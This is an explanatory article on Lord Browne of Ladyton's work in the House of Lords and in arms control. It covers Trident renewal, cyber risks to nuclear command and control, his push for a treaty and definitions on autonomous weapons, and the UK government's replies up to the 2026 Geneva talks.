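# Lord Browne of Ladyton on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control

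## Who is Des Browne, and how did he come to work on nuclear risk?

Des Browne, Lord Browne of Ladyton (born 1952), is a Scottish Labour politician who was the United Kingdom's Defence Secretary from May 2006 to October 2008 and sat in the House of Lords from July 2010 to February 2026. As a peer he pressed ministers on the use of artificial intelligence in weapons that choose their own targets and in the systems that control nuclear forces. He had already worked on nuclear policy for years, first in government and later through two private organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN).

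### The weapons, the warning systems and the treaty talks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. On most readings, this includes a munition that circles over an area until its sensors match a radar signal and then dives on the transmitter. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control is not an AWS, because the pilot picks the target. States dispute where to draw the line among the many weapons in between, such as ships' guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles. Diplomats at the United Nations usually speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are autonomous weapons that can kill people.

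Their main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so one state can stop it from recommending new law. A new protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

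Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, support a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. In Britain the chain runs from the prime minister, who alone can authorise a launch, to a submarine on patrol. AI could be used at any stage, from sorting radar returns to advising the person who decides. An error early in the chain can do as much harm as one at the end, because a leader who believes a false warning may give a valid order to launch.

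### From the law to the Trident vote

Browne began as an apprentice solicitor in 1974 and became an advocate, the Scottish equivalent of a barrister, in 1993. He worked mainly in child law. In 1997 he won the seat of Kilmarnock and Loudoun for Labour, and held it until 2010. After junior ministerial posts covering Northern Ireland, work and immigration, he joined the Cabinet in 2005 as Chief Secretary to the Treasury. A year later Tony Blair made him Defence Secretary. British troops were then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the government had to decide whether to replace the submarines that carry Trident missiles, the country's only nuclear weapons.

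The government put the question to the House of Commons on 14 March 2007. Under the motion, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research body, MPs were to support the steps necessary to maintain a "minimum strategic nuclear deterrent" beyond the life of the existing system. They were also to support further steps towards meeting Britain's disarmament responsibilities under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which the recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament and other states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett opened the debate for the government. According to the Acronym Institute, she insisted that the decision was not irreversible and left the question of new warheads to a later Parliament, while Browne presented it as a decision to build a new generation of submarines.

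The motion passed by 409 votes to 161, though the voting-records site TheyWorkForYou lists 408 to 160 under *Trident Replacement* (2007). The government's position was weaker than this margin suggests. Both main parties had imposed a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party can give its MPs, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted 88 Labour rebels, around a third of the party's backbenchers. Several ministerial aides and the deputy leader of the Commons resigned so that they could vote against the motion.

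### How he squared renewal with disarmament

Less than a year later, Browne addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing body in which states negotiate arms control treaties. He said he had come because defence ministers rarely appear there. The speech, Browne (2008), *Laying the Foundations for Multilateral Disarmament*, is his fullest statement of how he reconciled the two positions.

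The existing treaties had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, and Browne thought they were still too weak for any recognised nuclear power to disarm immediately and alone. Britain would therefore keep a minimum deterrent but continue to reduce it. When the government decided to renew the system, it had cut operationally available warheads by a further 20 per cent, to fewer than 160. Browne read the NPT as requiring every signatory to create conditions in which the nuclear states could give up their weapons, and he denied that this gave the five recognised nuclear powers a "get out" clause. Visible cuts mattered to him partly because other governments could use their absence as an excuse for intransigence.

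The most concrete part of the speech was about verification. As arsenals shrink, a single hidden warhead matters more, so states need more confidence in inspections with each reduction. But an inspector who sees too much of a warhead may learn how to build one. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment was working on this problem with Norwegian defence laboratories. Browne offered to host a technical conference for the weapons laboratories of the five recognised nuclear powers before the 2010 NPT review. He also said he wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory", a phrase he took from Beckett.

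On this account, renewal lets Britain keep its nuclear weapons while governments build the conditions for giving them up. The reasoning is coherent, but Browne named no level of trust or inspection at which Britain would disarm, so a government could renew its submarines every generation on the same grounds. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) welcomed the speech but made a related complaint that verified destruction of warheads would not on its own bring about the change the government said it wanted. CND asked Britain to back a draft Nuclear Weapons Convention that provided for total, phased and parallel disarmament.

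Negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for bombs had stalled in Geneva, and some commentators wanted a smaller group of like-minded countries to negotiate the treaty elsewhere. In one passage, Browne replied that this missed the point of the Conference, the only body where all the nuclear-armed states sat down with the rest. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice about the CCW. They can stay in a forum that includes the major military powers and moves at their pace, or leave it and risk an agreement without them.

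After leaving office, Browne co-chaired the Trident Commission with Sir Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative Defence and Foreign Secretary, and Sir Menzies Campbell, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats. *The Trident Commission*, by the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, describes the commission as a cross-party inquiry that ran under BASIC from 2011 to 2014. The commission's final report, which BASIC published on 1 July 2014, recommended that Britain keep a nuclear weapons capability and gave weight to the damage the country would suffer if an adversary could strategically blackmail it.

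Naval Technology reported that the commissioners were split over continuous at-sea deterrence, the practice of keeping at least one armed submarine on patrol at all times. Some wanted to maintain it while other nations modernised their arsenals, and others thought that conditions allowed Britain to relax it. Browne had already argued in public that Britain could and should end continuous patrols. His position was some way from the official policy of the department he had once run, though still well short of CND's. *Trident report just the start of the debate on UK nuclear future*, an article in The Conversation, found the commission's main conclusion unsurprising given its membership, but saw significant movement in the members' underlying thinking.

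In 2021 the government's Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy raised the ceiling on the British warhead stockpile. Browne, who as a minister had justified Trident renewal by pointing to falling warhead numbers, wrote to *The Times* in protest with Ernest Moniz, then NTI's chief executive. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of the letter, published that April, they argued that London had "inexplicably abdicated" its leadership on disarmament.

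### The two organisations

In January 2007 four American elder statesmen, among them Henry Kissinger and the former senator Sam Nunn, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. President Obama took up the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009. A British counterpart, the Top Level Group of Parliamentarians for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-proliferation, was formed that October with Browne as its first convenor, a post he held until March 2014. Its members came from all three main parties and included most of the foreign and defence secretaries of the previous two decades, several retired chiefs of the defence staff and two former secretaries general of NATO. The group carried weight because few of its members could be dismissed as lifelong opponents of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2010 Browne led delegations to Washington and Moscow.

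The ELN grew out of this group. *The European Leadership Network* (2011), an article in the journal *Cadmus*, says it was established in June 2010 through a partnership between the Top Level Group and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The ELN's *About* page gives the founding year as 2011. It describes the network as a charity with more than 450 past, present and future European leaders as members, and a remit that has widened from disarmament to unintended war and the risks of new military technology. According to the network's *Des Browne* page, Browne co-founded it with Ian Kearns, its director until July 2016, and has chaired it since it began.

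NTI is an older and larger organisation, based in America. *Risky Business* (NTI, 2021) recounts how Nunn and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, launched it in 2001 with Turner's money to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Browne joined its board and then became vice chairman in March 2014, helping with long-term planning and international outreach. He was also a paid consultant to NTI, an interest he declared when he spoke in the Lords.

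Both bodies' funding is therefore relevant. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) puts the year's spending at $23.2 million and attributes 47 per cent of revenue to individuals, 31 per cent to foundations, 19 per cent to corporations and 3 per cent to governments. NTI takes nothing from the US government, but its donors include the British Foreign Office. The European Leadership Network's *Current Funders* page also lists the Foreign Office, along with the German and Norwegian foreign ministries, several foundations and NTI itself. One of those foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, lists about $3.8 million in grants to the *European Leadership Network* between 2015 and 2023.

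Browne was questioning a government that helped to fund both of his organisations, though nothing in his public record suggests that this softened his questions. The consultancy matters more, because NTI campaigns for some of the measures he urged on ministers, including reviews of nuclear systems to prevent mistaken or unauthorised use. He made his case for multilateral disarmament in Geneva six years before he became NTI's vice chairman. His public warnings about software in nuclear systems date from his years at NTI.

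In March 2015 Browne and Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, received the Nunn-Lugar Award for Promoting Nuclear Security, partly for their work with the ELN. The award is named after Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, who in 1991 secured American funding to lock up and dismantle Soviet weapons. The kind of contact between Russians and Western Europeans that it recognised has since become much harder, and in 2025 Russia declared the ELN an "undesirable organisation".

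### The cyber warning of 2015

In November 2015, as Parliament prepared for a further decision on the new submarines, Browne warned that Trident might be vulnerable to cyber attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former UK Defense Secretary in Trident Cyber Warning* reported that he wanted an "end-to-end" assessment of the system. He relied on a 2013 report for the US defence department, which had warned that the United States and its allies "cannot be confident" that their defences would withstand a sophisticated attacker. He said the government had an obligation to assure Parliament that it had done this assessment, and that without it there was "no guarantee that we will have a reliable deterrent" or that the prime minister could use the system when he needed it.

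Rifkind, Browne's former co-chair, played the danger down, Business Insider reported. A submerged submarine has no internet connection for a hacker to exploit, which is a good reason for some calm. But its software and spare parts come from suppliers on shore, and its orders arrive through communications systems that other people maintain, which is why "end-to-end" was the most important part of Browne's argument. He had not shown that anyone could disable Trident, but he had asked who had checked and wanted the answer to go to Parliament.

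Supporters of the deterrent had as much reason to worry about this as critics, since a deterrent that may fail when needed deters less. Browne discussed the subject again in January 2017, in an interview on nuclear cyber security, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2017). His later questions about AI in NC3 extend the same concern from software an enemy might corrupt to software that might mislead its own operators.

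### What a peer can make a government do

As a backbench member of the Lords, Browne had three main tools. A peer can put an oral question to a minister in the chamber, and he and other members can then ask follow-up questions without notice for about ten minutes. This tests whether the minister understands the policy, but a practised minister can use up the time repeating a prepared answer. Written questions are better for getting detail. The government aims to reply within ten working days, and officials draft the answer carefully. It is then published in Hansard, the official record, where anyone can compare it with later answers. Ministers may still decline to answer, and they often do so on nuclear operations, citing national security.

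A select committee can examine a subject in more depth, spending a year taking evidence from officers, lawyers and engineers. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee, of which Browne was a member, did this in 2023. By convention, the government replies in writing within about two months, and the House usually debates the report, but ministers can reject every recommendation.

None of these tools can change policy by itself. The Lords can amend a bill, but the Commons can overturn the amendment. The government decides whether to open treaty negotiations, and Parliament has a formal say only before ratification. However, a persistent questioner can obtain a commitment in a minister's own words, which later ministers must repeat, refine or abandon in public.

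Browne retired from the House of Lords on 23 February 2026 under the House of Lords Reform Act 2014, which allows no return, according to the Lord Speaker's announcement in Hansard's *Retirement of a Member* (2026). His term as NTI's vice chair ran "from 2014 through 2026", according to a biography that accompanies NTI's *Statement by the EASLG*, an appeal from a group of former officials that he helps to lead. However, NTI's board list of 31 July still included him. He remains chair of the ELN's trustees in the Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees EUROPEAN LEADERSHIP NETWORK*. RUSI's *Lord Des Browne* profile also lists him as an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems.

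## Why did he want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and how did governments reply?

Browne made his case for a treaty in three speeches in the House of Lords. The first was on 19 November 2018, in a debate on a select committee's report about AI. The other two were on 18 and 25 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Conservative government replied that existing law covered these weapons. The Labour government that followed did not endorse a treaty either, and pointed to the talks in Geneva.

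### The demand for negotiations

In 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) ended its work by recommending that it meet again the next year, as it had done in both previous years. Browne told the Lords that almost every delegate had argued that humans should keep ultimate control over weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes Hansard. But the group could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The government's policy was to wait for the experts to finish. "I suggest to the Government that this expert discussion will never end," Browne said. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were meeting in Geneva that week, and he wanted them to take the subject back from their experts and start negotiating.

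He also thought Britain should lead, because the major military powers probably would not. He relied for this on Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who pointed out that leading British AI researchers had joined calls to prevent these weapons.

His remedy had a flaw, because the CCW's members also decide by consensus, so any state that could block progress among the experts could also block it at the members' own meeting. That happened at the treaty's review conference in December 2021, which ended without progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding measures. *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, put more of the blame on Russia, which had used the consensus rule as an effective veto on almost everything except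 a few more days of talks each year. Browne had blamed disputes over definitions and a lack of leadership. He did not propose leaving the CCW in any of the three speeches, which fits his defence of the Conference on Disarmament in 2008.

### Libya and the argument from inevitability

On 18 May 2022, Browne said that without an international ban it was "inevitable" that someone would eventually use autonomous weapons against British citizens or soldiers. His argument, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Queen’s Speech Debate*, started from Ukraine's use of facial recognition software to identify dead Russian soldiers so that their families could be told. He reasoned that the software might also recognise living people, and that someone could connect it to a weapon. He called this "not a remote possibility", because the UN had reported that an autonomous drone killed people in Libya in 2020.

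In its March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described drones and lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunting down retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. But it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that one had chosen its own target. Browne presented a plausible reading of the report as a reported fact, and repeated it a week later. He was more careful about Ukraine, calling reports of autonomous weapons there unconfirmed.

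His broader point about where the technology was heading does not depend on the Libya case. Activists say drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The word "inevitable" is harder to defend. A ban would not bind armed groups or hostile states that refused to join it, so an attack on British people that is bound to happen without a treaty could well happen with one. A more defensible claim is that a treaty would make such attacks rarer, by giving exporters a reason to refuse sales and making it more politically damaging to use the weapons. Browne said something close to this in the same speech, when he argued that a legal instrument would "play a major role in controlling their use".

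### Who answers for the decision?

Browne also argued that if no one is clearly responsible for a machine's decision to kill, a country will find it harder to settle accounts and make peace after a war. He added that the existing laws of war "were not designed to cope" with such weapons and that those laws alone could not control them.

Six months earlier, on 1 November 2021, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had asked what ministers made of calls at the GGE for a binding instrument. Baroness Goldie, a Conservative defence minister, replied that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness Goldie and Lord Clement-Jones during the 2019-2024 Parliament*. She said international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already provided "a robust principle-based framework".

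NATO had just published an AI strategy that emphasised lawfulness, responsibility and accountability. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021), Browne's own question that day was whether Britain would publicly reaffirm its commitment to ethical AI and show leadership on lethal autonomous weapons. He did not mention a treaty in the question. Goldie told him to wait for the Defence AI Strategy, which was already late.

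She was more direct with Lord Coaker, then in opposition, who wanted an unequivocal promise that humans would oversee any use of lethal force. "It is not possible to transfer accountability to a machine," she said, according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament, adding that humans remained responsible whatever the level of autonomy.

This principle is sound, but it does not identify the person responsible. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon over a road thought to carry only military vehicles, and its software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. The state is still responsible for an unlawful attack. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the commander, the programmer and the official who approved the weapon may all have had neither. A court could then find that the attack was unlawful without being able to convict anyone.

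The same can happen when an ordinary missile's guidance fails, but autonomy widens the gap because more of the decision rests on software whose behaviour nobody foresaw. A treaty would narrow the gap only if it spelled out what a commander must know about a weapon before using it. Browne did not go into that much detail, but he did say that the people responsible for such weapons should be elected civilians who understood them.

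Browne's claim about existing law is easier to defend in a weaker form. To argue for a treaty, he only needed to show that the general principles of IHL gave commanders and engineers too little guidance on autonomous weapons, even if those principles already applied. IHL is general by design, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters with any weapon. But states have often added specific rules, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers under the CCW.

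### The Post Office comparison

He came closest to showing this with an example from outside warfare, in a speech on 25 May 2022 (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*). From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The software was faulty and showed shortfalls that did not exist. More than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, faced prosecution based on its data. Some went to prison, hundreds lost their livelihoods, and Browne said there was at least one suicide.

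Browne traced the Post Office disaster to a change in the rules of evidence. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a court relied on its output. In 1999, on his account, a presumption that computers worked correctly replaced that requirement, and anyone who disagreed had to produce evidence of a fault. A sub-postmaster could hardly do that with a system that only the Post Office and its supplier could inspect. "We cannot have a presumption of infallibility for the decisions of lethal machines," Browne said. He wanted the opposite presumption, "or meaningful human control".

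The point about the burden of proof applies well to autonomous weapons. The family of someone killed in a strike would be in a worse position than the sub-postmasters, because the armed forces would hold the weapon's records and could keep its software secret. Requiring the armed forces to prove that the weapon had worked properly would put the burden on the side that had the evidence.

The same rule might be impossible to satisfy if it were applied before a weapon enters service. One speaker at a UK Parliament evidence session said it was unclear whether there was a proven way to test systems that adapt and behave less predictably, because the same test may give different results each time. Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo told a parliamentary committee that unpredictability was intrinsic to the technology and that better knowledge of the systems would not remove it. If she is right, Browne's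 presumption would effectively ban the more adaptive weapons, though simpler automatic ones could still pass.

In another respect, the comparison works against him. He offered Horizon as a case of "nonhuman-centred decision-making", but managers and lawyers decided to prosecute, and courts convicted. People were involved at every stage, and they believed the computer. An operator with a few seconds to approve a target has far less chance to question the computer's output than a court with weeks to hear a case. Horizon is therefore a warning about human involvement in name only, and meaningful human control addresses that problem only if the operator has the knowledge and time to reject a target.

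Browne also said that the laws of war were not designed for autonomous weapons, just as the laws of evidence were not designed for computers. His own account of Horizon contradicts the claim about evidence, because the 1984 Act contained a rule written for computers. Lawmakers removed it and relied on a general presumption instead. That history is a better answer to Goldie than his comparison, because Goldie also relied on general principles where others wanted a specific rule.

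### Involvement and control

Goldie's other assurance in November 2021 was that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Three peers pressed her for a firmer assurance, but she did not say yes to any of them. Lord West wanted a human somewhere in every chain of decisions that ended in a death, Coaker asked for a promise of oversight, and a third peer asked whether a person would take part in every decision to kill.

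Meaningful human control requires at least that a person understand the weapon and be able to direct or stop its use of force. Context-appropriate human involvement has no such minimum. Over a city, it might mean that an officer approves each target, but on a warship under missile attack, it might mean only that someone switched on the defensive guns and set the area they cover. Involvement can also come long before an attack, when engineers design the weapon or lawyers review it, whereas control implies the power to change what happens. Under the British formula, the government using the weapon judges how much involvement is appropriate.

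One practical reason for this flexibility is that nobody could approve each shot in time against a salvo of incoming missiles. But a standard that can mean so many things is hard to break, and Parliament can't easily check whether it is being met.

In June 2022 the government went further in a policy paper, saying that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without such involvement "are not acceptable". The Bishop of Oxford then asked whether ministers would support a treaty that banned those weapons and regulated other autonomous weapons. Goldie replied that Britain did not support calls for further legally binding rules, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022).

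The two standards later moved closer together in Geneva, where the GGE's draft came to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that at early talks in 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for either such judgement and control or meaningful human control.

### The case against a treaty

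The best objections to a treaty are more practical than Goldie's appeal to IHL. One is verification, the subject of Browne's own speech in Geneva in 2008. Inspectors can at least count warheads, but autonomy is largely a matter of software, and a drone that needs a pilot's approval today may not need it after an update. An inspector would have to read the weapon's code, which few armed forces would allow, and the owner could change the code after the inspector left. Treaties without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban on such weapons, which has no inspectorate.

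A treaty might also restrain only the countries least likely to misuse the weapons. If Russia stayed out, British troops could face autonomous weapons that their own government had given up. A ban could also lead to more civilian deaths, because some of these weapons may prove more precise than people. Software does not get tired, frightened or angry, and a munition that can recognise a civilian vehicle might break off an attack that a soldier would have carried through.

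The last point is mainly an argument against a total ban, and Browne did not always say whether he wanted one. In a single speech he called for "regulation", warned of what would follow without "an international ban", and wanted the weapons "banned in lethal autonomous mode". Many treaty supporters favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons people cannot control and regulate the others. This could allow precise weapons, provided someone could show that they were precise. It would not stop states from cheating or refusing to join, and Browne addressed neither problem in these speeches. He argued instead that systems outside human control offered no lasting advantage, and that the government should not ask its troops to use immoral weapons.

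He also thought that a treaty would help British industry, since companies need to know what they may build. He cited leaders of the German engineering industry, who had asked that week for specific EU law on autonomous and dual-use weapons because they could not be expected to set the limits themselves. They complained that the rules were imprecise and that this harmed export controls. Their complaint supports clear law, which Parliament or the EU could pass without waiting for a treaty, and it counts against a treaty whose central terms states have left vague in order to agree.

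### The Labour government's answers

After Labour took office in July 2024, Browne put the question to his own party. Coaker, the minister who replied, had demanded a guarantee of human oversight from Goldie three years earlier.

Browne asked whether the government supported an international treaty on autonomous weapons. In his written answer of 23 October 2024, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Coaker did not say whether it did. He pointed to the GGE's mandate, which Britain and other states had strengthened in 2023. The mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open both a binding treaty and a political declaration. Coaker wrote that Britain would work "constructively and proactively" to fulfil the mandate.

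Browne then asked about that year's resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly. On 12 November Coaker replied that Britain had "joined 161 other states" in voting for it a week earlier. The correct figure was 160 other states. The committee vote was 161 in favour, including Britain, with 3 against and 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York rather than treaty negotiations, so Britain could vote for it without changing its position on a treaty. The campaign group complained that a few heavily armed states had cut down the resolution's scope.

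In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, told the GGE that its draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. Britain did not join them, although Richard Moyes of Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) that it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. Two months later, an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty answered that the CCW and its expert group were the "appropriate forum", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). In a working paper for that year's CCW meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) called the expert discussions "constructive and detailed". Reaching Critical Will recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate.

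The General Assembly had meanwhile taken up another resolution, which called on CCW members to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation". It passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

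### Geneva in 2026

The expert discussion, which Browne had said would never end, produced an agreed text. According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report included the set of elements its mandate had asked for. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had by then said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

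The CCW's review conference began on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced that states would "elaborate" an instrument under IHL and that experts would report back in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

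Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting, according to a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. The states must now write an instrument, whereas before they only had to list what one might contain, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

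Browne had left the Lords nine months before. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the countries that resisted binding rules at the conference.

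## Why did he press for a definition of an autonomous weapon?

A treaty on autonomous weapons has to define the weapons it covers. When Browne asked ministers to negotiate one in 2018, the definition British forces used covered no existing weapon, and he argued that it had to change. Later, when the Ministry of Defence had no working definition, he argued that even a provisional one would be better than none.

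### A machine that understands intent

The older definition appeared in a 2017 manual on unmanned aircraft, where the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system only followed preset rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. The ministry wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that none were likely to exist for many years, "if at all".

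To use a loitering munition built to destroy air defence radars, an operator loads a library of radar signals, marks out an area and launches it. The munition circles until it detects a transmission. Its software compares the signal with the library, and if they match, the munition dives on the source. Nobody has approved an attack on that particular radar, and the operator may not have known it was there.

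The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The munition clearly fits that definition. Under the British definition it was merely automated, because it matches signals by rule and cannot understand why its commander wants the radars destroyed. It would not have counted as an unmanned aircraft either, since the manual excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return. A British government could have bought thousands of these munitions and truthfully said that, by its own definition, it owned no autonomous weapons.

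In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said in a general report on AI that the government's definition was "clearly out of step" with those used elsewhere. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* also quotes the committee's fear of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". The committee wanted the government to align its definition with the others within eight months, with help from a panel of military and AI experts.

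Browne took up the point that November. According to the text on Parallel Parliament, he said Britain's definition limited its part in the international debate "because it speaks a different language". Other delegations in Geneva were discussing weapons that pick their own targets, while Britain's term referred to machines that understand a commander's purpose. A British promise about autonomous weapons therefore gave them very little information about what British forces might buy.

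Two of his other claims are weaker. He said the definition blocked any international agreement on terms. One state's eccentric definition can't have helped, but in the same speech he also complained of too little leadership from major military powers, though he credited France and Germany with taking the lead. He also said the definition depended on there being no difference between "automatic" and "autonomous", but the manual distinguished sharply between them. The problem was that it set the threshold for autonomy so high that every existing weapon counted as automatic.

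Ministers were still waiting for experts in Geneva to agree on a definition, according to a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Browne did not want to leave the question to experts in Britain either. He said that the whole of society had a stake in it and that members of both Houses had been "largely silent".

### Two amendments and a late strategy

The 2018 committee did not have time to examine weapons properly and said they deserved a full inquiry. Browne wanted the Lords to set one up at once, but they took more than four years. Meanwhile, he tried to make a review a legal requirement.

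His first attempt, in March 2021, was an amendment to a bill that made it harder to prosecute service personnel over operations abroad. The amendment would have required the Defence Secretary to commission, within three months, a review of what increasing autonomy meant for legal proceedings against service personnel, with a report to Parliament within a year. In Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate* (2021), Browne asked whether the bill protected a drone operator who supports troops overseas from a control room in Britain. He expected the answer to be complex, and thought a court might one day disagree with whatever a minister told him. Goldie offered him a meeting and he withdrew the amendment, warning her that it might return.

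The proposal returned in November, almost word for word, in the Armed Forces Bill. Goldie objected that a report would be a snapshot of a fast-moving subject and would take staff away from building the controls. Browne conceded the point. According to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Debate*, he said he wanted a way for the government to report to Parliament, so that a 24-year-old sent to work with these weapons would "know with confidence that he or she is acting within the law". He was also more careful about Libya than he would be the following May, acknowledging that the UN report did not explicitly say the drone had killed anyone.

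In that debate, Goldie also explained more fully that context-appropriate human involvement meant a person exercising "some form of control over the effect" of a weapon in a way that satisfied IHL. A person could exercise this control in real time or by setting clear limits for the system beforehand. The radar-hunting munition could pass this test because its operator chose the area and the library of signals.

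Ministers referred Browne to the Defence AI Strategy for anything more. The government had promised it in March 2021. That November Goldie told him that officials had said it would come in the autumn, and that she had pointed out to them that autumn had "pretty well come and gone", as Parallel Parliament records. On 18 May 2022 he complained in a speech that there was "still no sign of it". A week later he told peers that the minister's only response to that speech had been a promise to publish before the summer recess. He had particular reason to be impatient because the government had said it would review its definitions as part of the strategy. In the same speech, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, he urged the Commons Defence Committee to investigate which military AI capabilities ministers wanted and how they would use them.

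The strategy, published in June 2022, proposed using AI throughout defence, from "'back office' to battlespace", and described a spectrum of ways to divide work between people and machines. The ministry also promised to explore a system for licensing military AI operators and regularly recertifying them. A policy statement published alongside the strategy set out five ethical principles, one of which required AI systems to be reliable and secure. It also called weapons without context-appropriate human involvement unacceptable. But the ministry still had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon.

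### What he asked in the 2023 inquiry

The House of Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Lord Lisvane, a former Commons official, chaired it. Its members included Browne, Clement-Jones and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who had backed both of Browne's amendments.

The committee took evidence for ten months from scientists, ethicists, campaigners and officials, who disagreed widely about the risks. Houghton later described some of the expert witnesses as "technical doom-mongers". Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member and former defence minister, said he had worried at first that the committee might want to regulate the technology out of existence.

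On 7 September 2023 the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, with a general and a senior official. The transcript, House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), shows Browne pursuing three subjects, beginning with training data. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes had explained that if most of the ministry's pictures of enemy tanks showed them against European greenery, the ministry could generate artificial pictures of tanks in deserts and jungles. Browne replied that synthetic data is also made by people, who bring their own biases to it, and that generative AI might make those biases worse. He asked whether it was almost impossible to eliminate them. "Eliminating bias absolutely is impossible," the general agreed, adding that the ministry could only control for the biases it knew about.

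Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check that any new weapon can be used lawfully. Browne then asked whether a "black box", a system that even its builder does not understand, could pass this review. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, did not say whether a black box would fail, but he said that people needed to understand how a weapon operated and that it had to prove reliable.

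It was Browne's most searching question, because a system can be reliable without anyone understanding how it works. An image-recognition system might identify the right vehicle in thousands of trials without anyone being able to explain how, or to predict which unfamiliar vehicle it would misidentify. If the ministry requires both reliability and understanding, it has to reject some systems that test well. Browne also asked when the ministry would resume publishing the results of its reviews. Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security.

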